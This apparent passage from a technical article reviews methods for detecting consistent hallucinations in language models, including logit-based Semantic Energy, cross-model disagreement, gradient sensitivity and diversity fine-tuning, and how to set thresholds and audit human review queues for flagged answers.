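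The ranking is still uncertain because there were so few questions. On the finance questions with GPT-4.1-mini, Stacked scored 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.82) and TopK scored 0.74 (0.66 to 0.81). On the 30 long-document questions, CoCoA's interval ran from 0.53 to 0.92. On every set, the leading method's interval overlapped with another method's. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two methods are equally good, especially when they score the same answers, but the significance tests compared each method only with chance, not with the others.

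Stacked also needs graded answers from the task it will be used on, and the researchers did not test it on unfamiliar tasks. On SQuAD, response length was the most informative measurement. Correct answers there are short extracts from a passage, so a detector that learned to flag long answers could fail on a task that requires them.

### Logits and Semantic Energy

A model first gives each possible token a raw score called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. With two possible tokens, logits of 20 and 17 give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and so do logits of 10 and 7.

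Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that this step discards useful information, because logits tend to be higher on material that the model has learned well. They define a token's energy as the negative of its logit. To score a cluster, they average the energy over the tokens of each answer, add up the averages and divide by the total number of samples. If the average logit is 20 and there are ten samples, a cluster containing all ten answers scores −20, and one containing six scores −12. Lower scores mean greater confidence. The score depends on both agreement and the size of the logits, so two questions whose answers each form a single cluster can have different scores.

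Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B and ERNIE 21B on TriviaQA and a Chinese question set. On single-cluster questions, Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.50. Across all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. They report that in some datasets nearly half of the consistent answers were wrong, so semantic entropy left many errors undetected.

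Average token probability would be a harder baseline to beat, and comparing against it would show whether the logits add anything that the probabilities lack. The size of the logits also isn't guaranteed to be meaningful. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so any link between the logits' size and the model's knowledge is an empirical pattern that may differ between models.

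### Answers from a second model

If one model always names G12D and another always names G12C, each model's answers are consistent but conflict with the other's. The cross-model disagreement method, which Pawar and colleagues attribute to Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), compares the similarity of answers within and across models. It needs only the models' text output, so it works with closed commercial models. When the first model answers a question consistently, even one answer from the second could expose a conflict.

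The benefit depends on how often the models make the same errors. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions consistently and gets 100 wrong. The second model disagrees with 135 of the 900 correct answers because of its own mistakes.

| Wrong answers both models share | Answers flagged | Wrong answers among those flagged | Wrong answers left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 225 | 90 | 10 |
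| 60 | 175 | 40 | 60 |

Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap for one pair of models, which is close to the first row. Two models could share more errors if they learned from similar text or one learned from the other's outputs. An operator can measure the overlap by taking the first model's graded errors and counting how often the second gives the same wrong answer.

A disagreement between two models does not show which one is right. A weaker second model will also produce more false alarms, because it will contradict more of the first model's correct answers.

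### Gradient sensitivity

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) look for signs that a consistent answer depends on fragile memorisation. They suppose that a model learns a well-established fact from many contexts, so a small disturbance hardly affects the model's support for the answer. A memorised mistake should have narrower support and be easier to disturb.

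Their test uses gradients, which show how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its loss on an answer:

1. The model writes an answer at temperature 0.1, and software picks out the main name in it.
2. The software calculates the gradient for the tokens of that name, using the parameters in the model's last block of layers.
3. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates the gradient again.
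4. It multiplies the length of the first gradient by one minus the cosine of the angle between the two.

If the first gradient has a length of 10 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 1. If noise turns the gradient further and the cosine falls to 0.2, the score is 8.

Liew and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on three question sets, keeping only questions on which five sampled answers were highly consistent. The gradient score had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Discrete semantic entropy reached 0.76 on one set, where the gradient score was only 0.005 higher. If the answers to every question had formed a single cluster, discrete semantic entropy would have scored 0.50, so some answers must still have disagreed. The test is therefore easier than one made up entirely of repeated errors.

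The results on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions are more encouraging. The gradient score had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.70 on three models, while discrete semantic entropy scored 0.43 to 0.54.

The method's lead also depends on how the researchers labelled the answers. In the broader test, with all questions included, the gradient score led in all 12 combinations of model and question set when they used BERTScore to label answers as right or wrong, but in only six when they used word overlap. Liew and colleagues attribute the gap to word overlap rejecting valid paraphrases, which is plausible, but BERTScore can accept an answer with one wrong name or digit. In one of their published examples, the reference answer itself is plainly wrong. The question asks which certificate people often earn after graduating from high school, and the reference answer is "elementary school education certificate".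 The model answered "GED", an American alternative to a high-school diploma, which counted as a hallucination and received a very high score.

It is also unclear whether the score measures fragility. The theory concerns small disturbances, but for Llama 3 8B the default noise was about 14 times as large as the representation of the question. The score may also partly measure ordinary confidence, because the length of the gradient tends to shrink as the model's probability for a name approaches 1. Across 100 answers, the researchers found a correlation of 0.86 between the score and a direct measure of how sharply the loss curves. But that curvature also tends to shrink as confidence rises, so it would be useful to compare the score with the probability of the name alone.

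The method needs the model's weights and took about twice as long as the sampling baselines in a test on Llama 2 7B. It is better suited to answers built around a name than to explanations or code. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag rare but true facts, since a model may have memorised those from very few examples too.

### Fine-tuning a model to vary its answers

An operator who controls the model can also train it to repeat the same answer less often. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B produced ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. They tried two ways to make the answers more varied.

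In the supervised version, the model learns several paraphrases of the correct answer to each training question. In the DPO version, it learns to prefer a list of varied paraphrases over a list of near-identical ones. Both versions teach the model to vary only its wording, but semantic entropy nevertheless rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This is likely because training spreads the model's probability over more continuations. The added continuations are mostly paraphrases when the model knows the fact, but include different guesses when it doesn't.

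The researchers set a threshold that left 80% of correct answers unflagged. At that threshold, the untrained model missed 33.7% of its errors on NQ-Open and 30.3% on SQuAD, while the supervised version missed 19.0% and 22.4% respectively. They report that raising the temperature or changing the sampling method did not produce the same improvement.

The next table gives averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The AUROC covers TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open.

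| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 64.8% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55.2% |
| Supervised, with paraphrases | 0.749 | 58.5% |
| DPO, with varied lists | 0.746 | 65.8% |
| Both diversity methods | 0.761 | 58.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about two-thirds of the supervised version's gain, and it beat that version in two of the nine combinations of model and question set. The loss of accuracy on TriviaQA is a more serious problem. Under the bell-curve approximation, with 20% of correct answers flagged, the untrained models would leave about 159 errors unflagged per 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The supervised version would leave 156, only slightly fewer, because it detects errors better but also makes more of them. The DPO version would leave 128, so it is the better choice on these figures.

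Li and colleagues also report that a fine-tuned model's entropy can predict errors made by the original model. An operator could therefore answer with the original and use the fine-tuned copy only for the flag, but would have to run both. Neither arrangement is possible with a closed model that the operator can't train. Training can also leave some repeated errors untouched, since a model that has firmly learned a false claim may just paraphrase it.

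### Checking against a trusted source

If a model gives KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib but the drug's prescribing information lists KRAS G12C, the prescribing information contradicts the model, however often and confidently the model gives that answer. No uncertainty score can provide this evidence, because these scores depend only on the behaviour of models. To check an answer, software or a person divides it into claims, finds relevant passages and decides whether they support, contradict or do not mention each claim.

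On the financial summaries that Pawar and colleagues used, no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.62 for three of the four models. Yet the source text for every summary was available, and the researchers used it to label the errors. They had GPT-4.1 compare each summary twice with the source text and a list of the text's key facts, looking for faults such as swapped companies, wrong figures and lost negations. They counted a summary as wrong if either comparison found a fault.

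This doesn't measure how accurate source checking is, because the comparisons themselves were the standard. They also relied on a prepared list of facts, which a live system would usually lack. Flagging a summary when only one comparison finds a fault also increases false alarms. If two comparisons each wrongly flagged 5% of good summaries independently, together they would wrongly flag almost 10%.

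Some documents also allow a simple check because they state the same information twice. A cheque gives the amount in both figures and words, so software could read each separately and compare them. A misread digit would usually cause a mismatch, even if the model misread it the same way in every sample.

Checking an answer against a source can also show that it has no support. Each set of long-document questions includes one that the document can't answer, such as the name of a company's chief AI officer. If the model supplies a name, the check can mark it as unsupported without proving it false. Outside such tests, an unsupported answer may still be true, because a search may miss the supporting statement or the source may omit it.

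Source checks also make repeated errors. Li and colleagues note that such methods depend heavily on retrieval quality. A search can return a passage about another person with the same name, or a source that is wrong or out of date. If a model copied a wrong figure from a document in its prompt, checking the answer against that document will confirm the mistake, so the reviewer needs an independent source.

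Some questions have nothing suitable to check an answer against. A reviewer can run code or redo a calculation without a reference text, but a forecast has no correct answer on record yet, and the facts of a private event may never have been written down. For such questions, a model can give the same answer in every sample, with high token probabilities, and a second model can agree, yet the answer is still unverified.

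## Sending flagged answers to a human reviewer

An operator can use uncertainty scores to decide which answers a person should check. The operator can set a threshold and review every answer that scores above it, or rank the answers and review as many as time allows, starting with the most uncertain.

### Setting a threshold or filling the reviewers' time

To set a threshold, a person first grades a set of answers from the same model and task. The operator then chooses a score that gives acceptable results on that set, for example by limiting false alarms or unflagged errors. Pawar and colleagues compare detectors at false-positive rates from 1% to 15%. To limit unflagged errors, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, choose the highest threshold at which the error rate among unflagged answers stays within a target.

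The graded set has to contain enough wrong answers to estimate the catch rate precisely. Suppose a person grades 200 answers, finds 20 wrong, and a threshold flags 14 of those 20. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%. A threshold also tends to perform better on the answers used to choose it than on new ones, so the operator should set aside some graded answers to test it.

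Ranking works well for a batch. If reviewers can check 100 answers a day, they take the 100 with the highest scores. Their workload stays the same, but if more than 100 answers are highly uncertain, some of those will go unchecked. A live system can't rank answers it has not yet produced, so it needs a threshold, and the length of its queue will vary.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The model repeats 40 of the wrong answers across samples, so they score zero. The other 60 vary between samples and score above zero. The operator's threshold flags 10% of the 900 correct answers and 70% of the varying errors. The review queue then holds 132 answers, of which 42 are wrong. A random selection of 132 answers would contain about 13 wrong ones, so the flag more than triples the number of errors the reviewer sees.

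The 868 unflagged answers still contain 18 varying errors that fell below the threshold and all 40 repeated errors. These 58 errors are 6.7% of the unflagged answers, compared with an error rate of 10% for the whole set.

To see what a lower threshold would achieve, suppose also that 640 of the correct answers score zero.

| Score | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 132 | 42 | 32% |
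| Above zero but not above the threshold | 188 | 18 | 9.6% |
| Zero | 680 | 40 | 5.9% |

If a review costs $3, checking the top group is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about $9. The threshold is $31 for the middle group and $51 for the answers at zero. Above $51, reviewing every answer is worthwhile, and the flag is useful only for choosing which to review first.

The 680 answers tied at a score of zero limit where the threshold can be set. The lowest threshold short of flagging everything gives a queue of 320 answers, which contains 60 of the 100 errors. The next step down flags all 1,000 answers. If reviewers have time for 500, the scores give no basis for choosing the other 180 from the tied answers. The software could pick them at random, which would find about 11 more errors, or rank them by another measure such as token probability.

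The ties also limit how safe the unflagged answers can be. Even at the strictest setting, 5.9% of the answers that score zero are wrong, so no threshold can meet a 5% error target. Phillips and colleagues found a similar "risk floor" when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. Entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly all the answers. When the researchers tuned a threshold to a strict target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. Adding a probe trained on graded answers lowered the floor. The study covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the floor may differ for larger ones.

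A high AUROC can hide the problem. In the same study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, even though many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero.

Now suppose a better model makes only 50 errors, but 40 of them are still repeated. The flag can then catch at most 20% of errors, down from 60%. If the threshold still flags 10% of correct answers and 70% of varying errors, the queue holds 102 answers, of which 7 are wrong, compared with about 5 in a random 102. The error rate among unflagged answers is 4.8%, barely below the 5% for the whole set. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so this example is plausible.

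The number of errors that reach users has fallen only from 58 to 43, but a reviewer who used to find 42 errors and now finds 7 might wrongly conclude that the system has become six times safer.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

An operator has to set the threshold again whenever the model, temperature, grouping method or task changes, because each affects how often the sampled answers appear to disagree. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers put 706 questions about radiology images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 500 from a public test set and 206 from routine clinical examinations. Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and once at 0.1, and people checked whether the low-temperature answer was right. The researchers then simulated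 withholding answers above a fixed entropy, but nobody reviewed the withheld answers in a working queue.

The table shows the results at their stricter threshold of 0.3. The shares and the last row come from the published counts and accuracies.

| Result at the same threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 372 | 207 |
| Share of wrong answers withheld | 77% | 50% |
| Share of correct answers withheld | 30% | 12% |
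| Accuracy before withholding | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers remaining | 79 | 158 |

The newer model was slightly more accurate overall, but twice as many of its wrong answers passed the filter. An operator who upgraded from GPT-4o and kept the threshold would have a shorter queue and more undetected errors. (The abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1's remaining answers, but the results for the two question sets add up to 68.3%, which also matches the reported gain of 13.5 percentage points.)

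The threshold of 0.3 is also less strict than it sounds. Wienholt and colleagues used base-10 logarithms, so it equals 0.69 nats. If a question's 15 answers split nine to six, it scores 0.29 and passes. At the looser threshold of 0.6, even a split of 4, 4, 4 and 3 passes. The researchers set the two thresholds at about one quarter and one half of the maximum score, rather than tuning them on graded answers. They recommend calibrating the threshold for each model and clinical application.

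The filter's effect depended as much on the type of question as on the model. On the public test set, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59% to 79% and kept 305 of the 500 questions. But it removed 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, a category in which GPT-4o was right only 14% of the time. Refusing every abnormality question would have raised accuracy to 74% and kept 375 questions. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding one hard category, which an operator could do without sampling.

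The filter did not help GPT-4.1 on abnormality questions. It left 31 of them, and the model answered only three correctly. That is an accuracy of 9.7%, slightly lower than the 12.8% before filtering. A single threshold for all four categories would give a radiologist the least protection on these questions about disease.

The researchers used selected two-dimensional images, so they describe the results as a best-case estimate for full scans. Each question cost about $0.72, including $0.61 for the model to compare its own answers in pairs.

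### Temperature and grouping in a test of clinical questions

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, tested GPT-4o on more than 1,600 questions adapted from examinations for British specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology. The questions came from a private database, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. It answered each question ten times and was right about half the time. This study also tested the semantic entropy score without a review queue.

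At temperature 1, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The discrete version's AUROC was 0.75 at temperature 1 but only 0.67 at temperature 0.2, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. A threshold chosen at temperature 1 would also usually flag fewer questions at 0.2.

Three specialists also judged 105 randomly chosen questions. They found that the software had grouped the answers correctly for only 30% of the questions, yet semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 against their judgements. Incorrect grouping can still produce a useful ranking if inconsistent answers end up in more clusters than consistent ones. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, and a better grouping method would require a new threshold.

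The published percentages imply that 21 of the 105 questions had a single cluster. The specialists judged the most common answer right on 19 of these, but on only three of the other 84. A rule that flagged every question with more than one cluster would have caught nearly all the errors, but the reviewer would have had to check 84 of the 105 questions. Despite the AUROC of 0.97, the queue would have been long because most of the answers were wrong.

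Two results cast some doubt on the 0.97. On the single-cluster questions, the specialists accepted 90% of the answers chosen from the largest cluster but only 57% of those chosen for their low perplexity. These figures should have been the same if each cluster contained only one meaning. The specialists also judged only about a fifth of the most common answers correct, far below the 50% that the software marked correct on the full set.

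Changing the medical specialty can also affect the score. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports semantic entropy results for three OpenAI models on clinical questions. GPT-4.1 was usually better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but not in clinical laboratory science. All the models did poorly on speech and language pathology. A hospital that tests a flag on cardiology questions therefore shouldn't assume it will work equally well in other departments.

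### Repeated runs in document work

Comparing answers is often easier in document work, because the model extracts facts from a text or assigns the text to a category. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven recent models whether ten papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown versions of brain tissue) met 23 reporting criteria. Each model answered each question yes or no five times. Two researchers assessed the same papers independently, and the table covers the cases on which they agreed.

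| Split of the five answers | Majority answer matched the researchers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

An assessment was much more likely to be wrong if even one of its five answers differed from the rest. But all five answers matched in 82% to 93% of assessments, depending on the model, so unanimous answers can account for many of the errors despite their low error rate. At 87%, 100 assessments would include about six errors among the 87 unanimous answers and about five among the 13 disputed ones. Reviewing only the disputed answers would therefore catch slightly fewer than half of the errors. Romanov and colleagues propose sending disputed cases to experts, but they did not test this.

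They also had the models extract laboratory measurements and experimental conditions from 18 papers on heart muscle. Of the extracted values, 76.4% were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. Some apparent errors were actually mistakes in the reference data, which the researchers noticed because almost every model contradicted them. A reviewer who audits repeated errors should therefore also check the reference answers.

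The number of answers sent to review depends on what counts as agreement. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated 1,019 items five times each. The ratings were identical for 632 items, so flagging any difference would send the other 387 (38%) to a reviewer. If ratings that pointed in the same direction counted as agreement, 102 items would go to review. The share of items with identical ratings also ranged from 32% to 90% depending on the type of bias, so the same rule would flag a much larger share of items for some types than for others.

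### Studies in which people reviewed disagreements

In several annotation projects, people have reviewed cases where different models disagreed. These projects are only indirect evidence about disagreement among repeated samples from one model.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used pairs of models to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. If both models gave the same text for a field, such as a doctor's address, the software accepted it. Otherwise, a person looked at both versions alongside the original page and decided what to record. In a test on one 380-field page, two people each worked with a different pair of models.

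| Pair of models | Word error rate of each model | After human review | Fields corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL | 8.7% and 4.4% | 3.0% | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 | 6.9% and 14.1% | 0.8% | 100 |

A final reviewer then compared the two corrected versions and changed another 16 fields, which reduced the word error rate to 0.3%. This reviewer had also been one of the first two, so the last check was not fully independent. The first reviewer accidentally left one entry blank, and only the second round of checking caught it. When Yi applied the method to 13,595 fields, the models agreed on more than 85% of them.

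Yi estimates that fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields should be wrong. The estimate is the product of the two models' error rates, which assumes that the models make mistakes independently. Yi also uses word error rates in place of field error rates, which are probably higher because a field can contain several words.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) describes a larger queue for checking documents against international accounting standards. Three models labelled 20,000 items as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. They split two to one on 8,795 items and gave three different labels on 44, and the project sent both groups to human annotators. It excluded the 11,161 unanimous items from human review and reserved them for training another model, so any error shared by all three models would enter the training data.

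*A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (2025) sent programming examples to people when models disagreed or had low confidence. It measured accuracy separately for the human-reviewed and automatic cases, and checked whether the automatic cases reached 90%. Measuring them separately is useful because a good overall average can hide a weak result in either group.

### Auditing the unflagged answers

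An interface should label an unflagged answer "no disagreement found" rather than "verified", because nobody has verified it. In practice, a system can easily treat the two as the same. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) describes a system that runs the same extraction several times and sends results with middling agreement to a person. It can often accept results with high agreement without further checks.

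*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) sets a stricter standard for its "high" confidence label. All runs must agree, and the source must clearly match the intended group of patients without any calculation or inference. If the runs agree but matching the patients required inference, the label is "medium". Even with this check on the source, a model can still misread it in every run.

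To estimate how many errors the flag misses, the operator has to review a random sample of unflagged answers. In the worked example, a sample of 100 from the 868 unflagged answers would contain about seven errors. Each sampled answer represents 8.68 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 61 missed errors, close to the true 58. Adding the 42 errors that the reviewer found among the flagged answers gives a total of about 103, so the flag caught about 41% of the errors.

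A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Seven errors in that sample could mean anywhere from about 30 to 120 missed errors overall, while a sample of 300 would narrow the range to roughly 40 to 85. Even if a sample of 100 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

The operator should also sample answers that score zero separately from those just below the threshold, because lowering the threshold can catch errors just below it but not errors at zero. Yi's method includes random checks of accepted fields for a similar reason, to test whether the two models still make mistakes independently.

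Audits need to continue after launch because a provider can change a model without the operator's involvement. Romanov and colleagues note that the behaviour of web-based models changes with interface updates and with the computing power that providers allocate. The share of flagged answers is easy to track, and a sudden change in it is a warning. But a fall could mean either that the model has become more accurate or that it repeats its errors more often, and operators can tell which only by grading answers.

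### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer can see either just a flag that the answer needs checking, or the competing answers and how often the model gave each one. For sotorasib, a list such as "G12C six times, G12D three times, another protein once" shows the reviewer what to look up. With only a flag, the reviewer would have to work out which part of the answer is doubtful.

Reviewers could also mistake the counts for votes on the right answer. In the test on organoid papers, a three-to-two majority was right only 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, little better than chance. The right answer may be missing from the list, too. In the environmental health study, in 22% of cases none of the five runs matched the human consensus, so a reviewer who chose only from the model's ratings would have been wrong.

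The available evidence concerns reviewers who saw a single suggestion from a model. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When they then labeled texts without seeing the model's choices, they took about 50% longer and agreed slightly less with each other and with the model. Agreement may have been higher with the labels visible because the suggestions helped, or because both annotators tended to accept them.

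Yi cites a 2025 study by Schroeder and colleagues, which found that model-generated labels made annotators more confident but no faster, and shifted their judgements towards the model's. Yi argues that showing two conflicting answers reduces this effect because there is no single suggestion to accept. This is plausible, but the transcription test did not compare displays.

Good suggestions do not guarantee better decisions. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, discuss a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their accuracy, although the model alone scored 90%. Wienholt and colleagues raise the concern that doctors might rely too much on the answers that remain after filtering, which they leave to future studies with users.

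The *IFRS Compliance Verification* project hid the models' labels from its annotators so that the labels could not influence them. The annotators wrote a short reason for each decision and could mark an item as difficult. An operator could combine the two approaches by revealing the competing answers only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement from the source. This would take longer, so it may only be worthwhile where errors are serious.

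Reviewers also need a way to record that a question has no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and found that models and people tended to disagree about the same texts. The disagreement often reflected an ambiguous text or coding rule. In the organoid study, the two researchers disagreed on 20.9% of assessments, and seven of the 23 criteria accounted for two-thirds of their disagreements. Rewriting those seven criteria would probably shorten the review queue more than repeatedly reviewing the same unclear cases.

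An operator can test the display by mixing expert-graded answers into the queue and randomly showing reviewers either the mark alone or the competing answers. Comparing reviewers' accuracy and time would show which display works better for that task. The test would also measure how many errors reviewers miss. If they missed one in five errors in the worked example, they would correct about 34 of the 42 wrong answers in the queue.
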